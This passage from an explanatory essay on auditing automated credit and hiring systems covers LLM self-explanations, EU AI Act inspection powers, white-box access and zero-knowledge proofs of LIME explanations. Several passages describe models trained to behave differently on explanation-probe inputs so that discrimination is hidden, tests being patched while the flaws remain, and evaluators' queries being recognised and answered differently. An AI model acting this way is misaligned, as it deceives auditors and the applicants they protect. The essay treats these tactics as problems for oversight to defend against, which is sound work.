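An auditor can also ask the model for a counterfactual and check it with one more query. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, told ten older models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer, then submitted the edited text. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling of model size. When prompted to identify the key evidence first, the models produced edits that matched human explanations better but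 changed the answer less often, so a more convincing explanation can be less accurate.

### LAMP and the weights that models report

Models can also attach numbers to their reasons. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, a paper for the 2026 AISTATS conference, use these numbers to fit a simple formula. For a CV, their procedure would

1. ask the model for a probability that the applicant should pass, a list of factors and a weight for each factor,
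2. change the weights slightly at random,
3. give the model the same CV and factors with the new weights, and ask for a new probability,
4. repeat this many times, and
5. fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the weights.

A large coefficient for budget experience would mean that the reported probability changes substantially when the weight on that factor changes. The method resembles LIME, but it varies the model's reported weights instead of the input. It does not require access to the model's parameters or internal probabilities.

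Chen and colleagues tested four models on film reviews, potentially harmful prompts and hate speech. The formulas, which used the weights the models reported, accounted for 16% to 42% of the variation in the reported probabilities. The researchers also rewrote texts to reflect different weights and asked the model for new probabilities and weights. The formulas predicted the new probabilities from the new weights better than a constant guess of 0.5 did.

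This shows that the numbers a model reports are somewhat consistent with each other, but not that the stated factors drove its original decision. The main procedure never changes the CV. A model could follow an instruction to give budgets more weight even if budgets had played no part in its first answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not judge whether the reasons are faithful.

They also asked three gastroenterologists whether the factors in medical cases pointed in the expected direction. The four models' agreement with the physicians ranged from 0.46 to 0.70, compared with 0.635 among the physicians. Like agreement with the law students who marked court judgments, agreement with the physicians does not show what a model relied on.

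### Stability of word-by-word explanations

An auditor who distrusts a model's stated reasons can instead use the word-removal method of Zhang and colleagues. They also compared the method's stability across types of model by making small edits to news articles and film reviews.

Across 64,800 cases, the most important word changed 47.0% of the time for BERT and RoBERTa, two older models designed to analyse text. It changed only 12.5% of the time for four versions of Qwen and Llama, which generate text. The largest of these four, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 8.3%. Size may explain much of the difference between the two groups, because the older models have about 0.1 billion parameters and the smallest of the others has 7 billion.

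Stability can also be an artifact of tie-breaking. If a model is so confident that removing any single word changes nothing, all the words tie. Zhang and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, which could select the same word before and after an edit. They checked that the difference remained when the predicted label stayed the same, but this doesn't rule out such ties.

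### True reasons that do not help the recipient

A provider may also use a language model only to write the letter, after another system has made the decision. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 models in this role, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The decisions came from rule systems for computer access and US public benefits, so he could calculate exactly which changes would reverse each refusal.

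In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The model's explanation cited the correct regulation but mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, no change to the cited facts could have reversed the refusal. The strongest models did much better. In cases with several reasons, the five commercial models gave explanations that could lead to approval 92% to 99% of the time, but their average was 84% when there were at least four independent reasons.

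A regulator that only asked whether the stated reasons were correct would miss most of these failures. Three language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, and these ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge distinguished them almost perfectly.

The letter-writing model also needs to be given the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B's success rate fell from 97% to 58%. A provider that gives a language model only an application and a refusal may therefore get a letter that reads like the specific reasons the law requires but does not describe the procedure "actually applied".

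Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the success rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90%. A provider with a rule system can go further by calculating the complete list of these rules and giving it to the model. If a language model makes the decision, there is no such list to calculate, so an auditor has to compare the model's stated reasons with its decisions on edited CVs.

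## What further access would allow

An auditor who submits edited CVs or invented loan applications can show what changes a decision. But she cannot be sure that the system answering her also decides real cases, and she will probably miss an effect that occurs in one case in a million. She also learns nothing about the data used to build the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude from their bounds that only an auditor with more access to the model can check explanations in complex settings, but they leave the question of which type of access to future research. Different types of access solve different problems, and each exposes something that the provider, or the people whose data it holds, may have good reason to protect.

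### Inspection powers under the AI Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce much of the EU's AI Act. For a bank's credit model, this is normally the authority that already supervises the bank. The European Commission's *Article 74*, an online edition of the article as it stood in July 2026, sets out what these authorities can demand for high-risk systems:

- Paragraph 12 gives them "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. Developers may have to provide this remotely, for example through a programming interface.
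- Paragraph 13 adds the source code, on a reasoned request. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.
- Paragraph 14 requires the authority to keep what it obtains confidential.

Rawal and colleagues write that regulators usually get data and outputs but no right to try new inputs, which is a loose description of these powers. Paragraph 12 does not mention outputs, and it covers the data used to develop the system, not the decisions a bank or employer later made with it.

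The EU AI Act does not rule out new queries. Article 74(13) presupposes that authorities can carry out tests. Authorities also have the general powers of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which include acquiring a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineering it. For software, these powers plausibly include submitting test inputs. But Article 74 does not expressly give authorities unlimited queries to a deployed system.

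Access to source code may also fall short of full access, because the trained parameters can be stored in a separate file. The code of the small credit model might show only that the program multiplies each term by a stored weight. An authority that had the code but not the weights could not tell whether postcode mattered.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the final start date of the postponed high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the inspection powers in Article 74 at their original date of 2 August 2026, but until the high-risk rules apply, providers can raise the same objection to an inspection as to the right to explanation in Article 86.

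Older systems may stay outside the high-risk regime for longer. If a bank puts a credit model into service in November 2027, the regime will cover it only if the bank later makes significant changes to the model's design. Banks and authorities may well disagree about whether retraining the same model on newer data is such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, like Rotterdam's, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

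The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some AI systems, including those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems provided by financial institutions. A CV filter that OpenAI built on its own model would fall to the AI Office, while a start-up's filter built on the same model would fall to a national authority. The AI Office can order operators to provide access to their systems and explain them, enter business premises, question staff and fine operators that refuse.

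### Access to general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 92* covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the developer's compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts.

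*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for access to the model's parameters and the servers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluation, which should make it harder for the developer to recognise the evaluators' queries and answer them differently.

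The Article 92 powers are much stronger than those in Article 74, but they apply to the model and not to the decisions others make with it. If a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, an Article 92 evaluation could examine the model in detail without revealing the bank's prompt, its threshold or which applicants it refused.

### Who has no access

Refused applicants, journalists and most researchers have none of these powers. An applicant can complain to an authority, which then decides whether to investigate. Researchers can take part if an authority appoints them as experts, but they must keep what they learn confidential.

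National bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, have slightly more access. They can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether an infringement occurred, *Article 77, EU AI Act* lets them ask that authority to organise technical tests with their close involvement. An equality body could therefore request a paired test of a CV filter even if it lacks the technical staff to run one.

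The public would still have to rely on findings whose evidence it cannot inspect, much as under the GDPR's closed procedure for trade secrets.

### The case for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* gives several reasons for going beyond queries. A model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. With queries alone, they also cannot examine a system's parts separately, such as a filter and the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them while leaving the underlying flaw in place.

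Suppose a credit model made of decision trees reverses its decision for one application in a million because of an unusual combination of income and postcode. An auditor would need about three million random queries for a 95% chance of submitting such an application. An auditor with access to the model's parameters could instead use a program to list every branch that tests the postcode, then concentrate on applicants who reach those branches.

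Parameters are less useful when auditors cannot read them directly. In Liu and Yang's tests on small neural networks, an AI auditor with unlimited queries and exact scores gained almost nothing from also seeing the parameters. The case for white-box access is stronger for large language models, where auditors can use gradients to search for harmful inputs and can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

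For decisions about people, what the paper calls outside-the-box access may matter more. This is information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system, such as its training data and internal test results. Even unrestricted access to the parameters does not let an auditor assess the data or the development method. The journalists who obtained Rotterdam's model had this problem because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations.

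Article 74 gives authorities outside-the-box access first and access to source code only as a last resort. This order makes sense for credit or recruitment systems, provided that authorities can also query them.

### Leaks, cost and competence

When Google lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, it argued against source-code access, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for a small model that an auditor can query without limit, but not for hidden triggers or faults in the training data.

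The more serious objection is that auditors could leak what they see. Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run the model, and training data may contain thousands of people's financial records. The paper proposes "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs programs on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. The auditor can still calculate gradients, study the model's internal workings and retrain it. Auditors can also work in secure facilities and accept legal duties of confidentiality, as they do in other industries. The same arrangement can protect personal data. For example, an auditor could calculate approval rates without taking any records away.

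Query access is not free of such risks either, because an outsider with enough queries can train a close copy of the model.

When the paper appeared in 2024, publicly known external audits of the leading models relied mainly on queries and limited documentation. The Commission's 2026 regulation makes much deeper access compulsory, but only for evaluations the Commission itself conducts. It also requires outside experts to have adequate security and stay independent of developers. The Commission considers any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months, which could exclude some of the people who know the models best.

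Cost is easier to deal with. If the AI Office finds that an operator broke the rules, it can reclaim the full cost of its supervision, including staff. AI auditors like the one Liu and Yang tested could also reduce the need for specialists, but they raise many false alarms, which people or programs would have to check.

Even if an auditor has secure access on the provider's own servers, the provider could still connect them to a different model from the one it deployed, but cryptography can prevent this.

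### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *ExpProof* applies this to LIME explanations. For a loan application, it would work as follows:

1. Before it receives applications, the bank publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the string, and the bank cannot later find different parameters that match it. The model's architecture, such as its number of layers, is public. The bank also publishes or commits to LIME's settings.
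2. The bank commits to a secret random number, and the applicant sends another with her application. The two numbers together determine which artificial variants of her application LIME will use, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
3. The bank runs the committed model on her application and all the variants, then fits LIME's linear formula to the outputs.
4. It generates a proof that it drew the variants correctly, that the committed model produced every output, and that the linear formula is close to the best possible fit.
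5. The applicant receives the decision, the explanation and the proof. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment without seeing the parameters.

Finding the best linear formula inside the proof would be slow, so the bank finds it in the ordinary way and proves only that it is good enough. LIME looks for the coefficients w with the smallest loss l(w), which combines the fitting error with a penalty for large coefficients. A standard technique provides a number g that no formula's loss can fall below. If

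l(w) − g ≤ ε

then the bank's formula is within ε of the best one. For example, if its loss is 0.412 and g is 0.410, a better formula could improve on it by at most 0.002.

*ExpProof* also tests a variant called BorderLIME, for an applicant so far from the decision boundary that everyone similar to her gets the same decision. BorderLIME searches outward from her application in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest point where it changed. This keeps the coefficients from all being 0, but they explain a different application from hers.

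The table shows the averages for neural networks, with 300 variants per explanation.

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes per proof. At 1.17 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take one server about 20 hours, which a bank could manage. An applicant can check her own proof in a fraction of a second, whereas comparing letters requires many recipients to cooperate.

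But the models were tiny. The networks had fewer than 1,000 parameters, and the random forests had five or six trees, compared with Rotterdam's 500. Rounding the networks' parameters to suit the proof software also reduced accuracy by about 1%. Each explanation requires proofs for hundreds of model outputs, so these times are a poor guide to how long the proofs would take for a large language model.

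### What the proof leaves open

The cryptographic commitment to a model may be more valuable than the explanation. If everyone sees the same commitment, and every answer comes with a proof that the committed model produced it, the provider cannot give auditors one model and applicants another, or change the model after an audit without publishing a new commitment. An auditor could then run paired tests and know that the results apply to the model that decides real cases.

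The proof does not show that the inputs are accurate. If the bank's records wrongly list missed payments, the model will still run correctly on those records and the proof will be valid. The applicant still has to check her own data.

A zero-knowledge proof that an explanation was computed correctly doesn't make the explanation informative in Günther and colleagues' sense, because a bank could prove that it had correctly repeated the applicant's score. A correctly computed LIME formula can also fit the model badly. Fixing LIME's settings in advance stops the bank from choosing them case by case, but the bank can still choose settings that generally suit it.

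The proof also cannot show that the model is fair. As *ExpProof* acknowledges, a provider can train a model to discriminate while producing harmless explanations. One way is to make the model behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. Rawal and colleagues tested such models. In all but one of ten experiments, no more than 5% of LIME and SHAP explanations gave the top rank to the feature that the model really used. If a provider committed to such a model, the proofs would confirm that its misleading explanations were correctly computed.

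Researchers have developed zero-knowledge proofs for training and for some measures of fairness, which could close part of this gap. A proof of training would show that the provider followed a stated procedure, but not that the training data were accurate or that the procedure was reasonable.

### Disclosures short of the model

Providers could reduce some of these limits by disclosing a few more facts about their explanations. The simplest addition would be for a letter to state which applicants its rule covers and what share of all applicants they are. Outsiders could then test the rule against other people's decisions, which they cannot do with SHAP values. They would also know how much evidence to collect. If the rule covers 1% of applicants, finding 100 of them takes about 10,000 random records.

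The provider could also state how much an application could change before the decision might change. *ExpProof* calls this distance the stability radius, and suggests calculating one radius that holds for everybody and proving it once. But if some applicants are extremely close to the decision boundary, that radius is almost zero. A separate radius for each applicant, equal to the distance to her closest counterfactual, would be more useful.

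If an auditor knew a limit on how fast scores can change, they could draw firm conclusions from a few queries. Suppose the score changes by at most 0.02 per €1,000 of income. The auditor queries one applicant's score at 20 incomes, from €2,500 to €97,500 in steps of €5,000. Every income up to €100,000 is within €2,500 of a tested one, so the auditor knows the applicant's score at any of these incomes to within 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05. This works only for a few features at a time, because testing every combination of 20 values for 20 features would take about 10²⁶ queries.

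Queries can disprove a stated limit on how fast a model's score changes, but confirming one requires full access or a cryptographic proof. If the score rises from 0.40 to 0.47 between €30,000 and €32,000, it rises by an average of 0.035 per €1,000, so any stated limit below that is false. Decision trees have no such limit, because their scores jump at the cut-offs.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a record of a black-box model, consisting of documented observations collected throughout its life and a readable model that must agree with all of them. If a new observation contradicts the readable model, whoever maintains the record must revise the readable model and document the change. Explanations for recipients, operators and auditors would all come from this record, so a provider could not easily give two people incompatible accounts.

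The idea comes from a philosophy of science in which a theory must fit everything observed but need not describe hidden causes. There is therefore no guarantee that the readable model is right about unobserved cases. In the small credit model, for example, a record covering seven of the eight kinds of applicant would leave the result for the eighth undetermined. Müller and colleagues demonstrate the method on one neural network and assume that the model does not change, so an updated model would need a new record.

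All these disclosures reveal something about the model, because information that helps a recipient predict other decisions also helps a competitor. A regulator can limit what competitors learn by deciding which facts recipients need and which only an authority should see.

### Access levels compared

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision and its explanation | Errors in the recipient's own data; contradictions in the letter | Whether the explanation is true | Very low |
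| Many recorded decisions and explanations | Approval rates by group; false rules, if their regions are large enough | What caused a pattern; rules with tiny regions | Privacy of the people in the records |
| Queries that return labels | That a feature changes decisions, and how often in the test population | Rare effects; whether the real system answered | Gradual disclosure of the model |
| Queries that return scores | Also effects too small to change a decision | Rare effects; whether the real system answered | Faster disclosure of the model |
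| Queries with a commitment and proofs | Also that one fixed model gave every answer and that the provider computed its explanations as agreed | Whether inputs are true, explanations informative and the model fair | Computing time |
| Stated regions, radii or slope limits, with proof where queries cannot confirm them | How the model treats cases similar to a known one | Its behaviour elsewhere | Partial disclosure of the model |
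| Documentation and development data | How the developer built and tested the system; faults in the data | What the deployed model does in new cases | Trade secrets; privacy of the people in the data |
| Full access to the model | Its output for any input; rare rules, if the model is readable | Who applies; whether the predictions come true | Theft or leaks of the model |
| Full access, plus data on applicants and outcomes | Also the accuracy of explanations across their regions, and error rates by group where outcomes exist | What refused applicants would have done; whether the law permits the criteria | All of the above risks, unless the auditor works in a secure environment |
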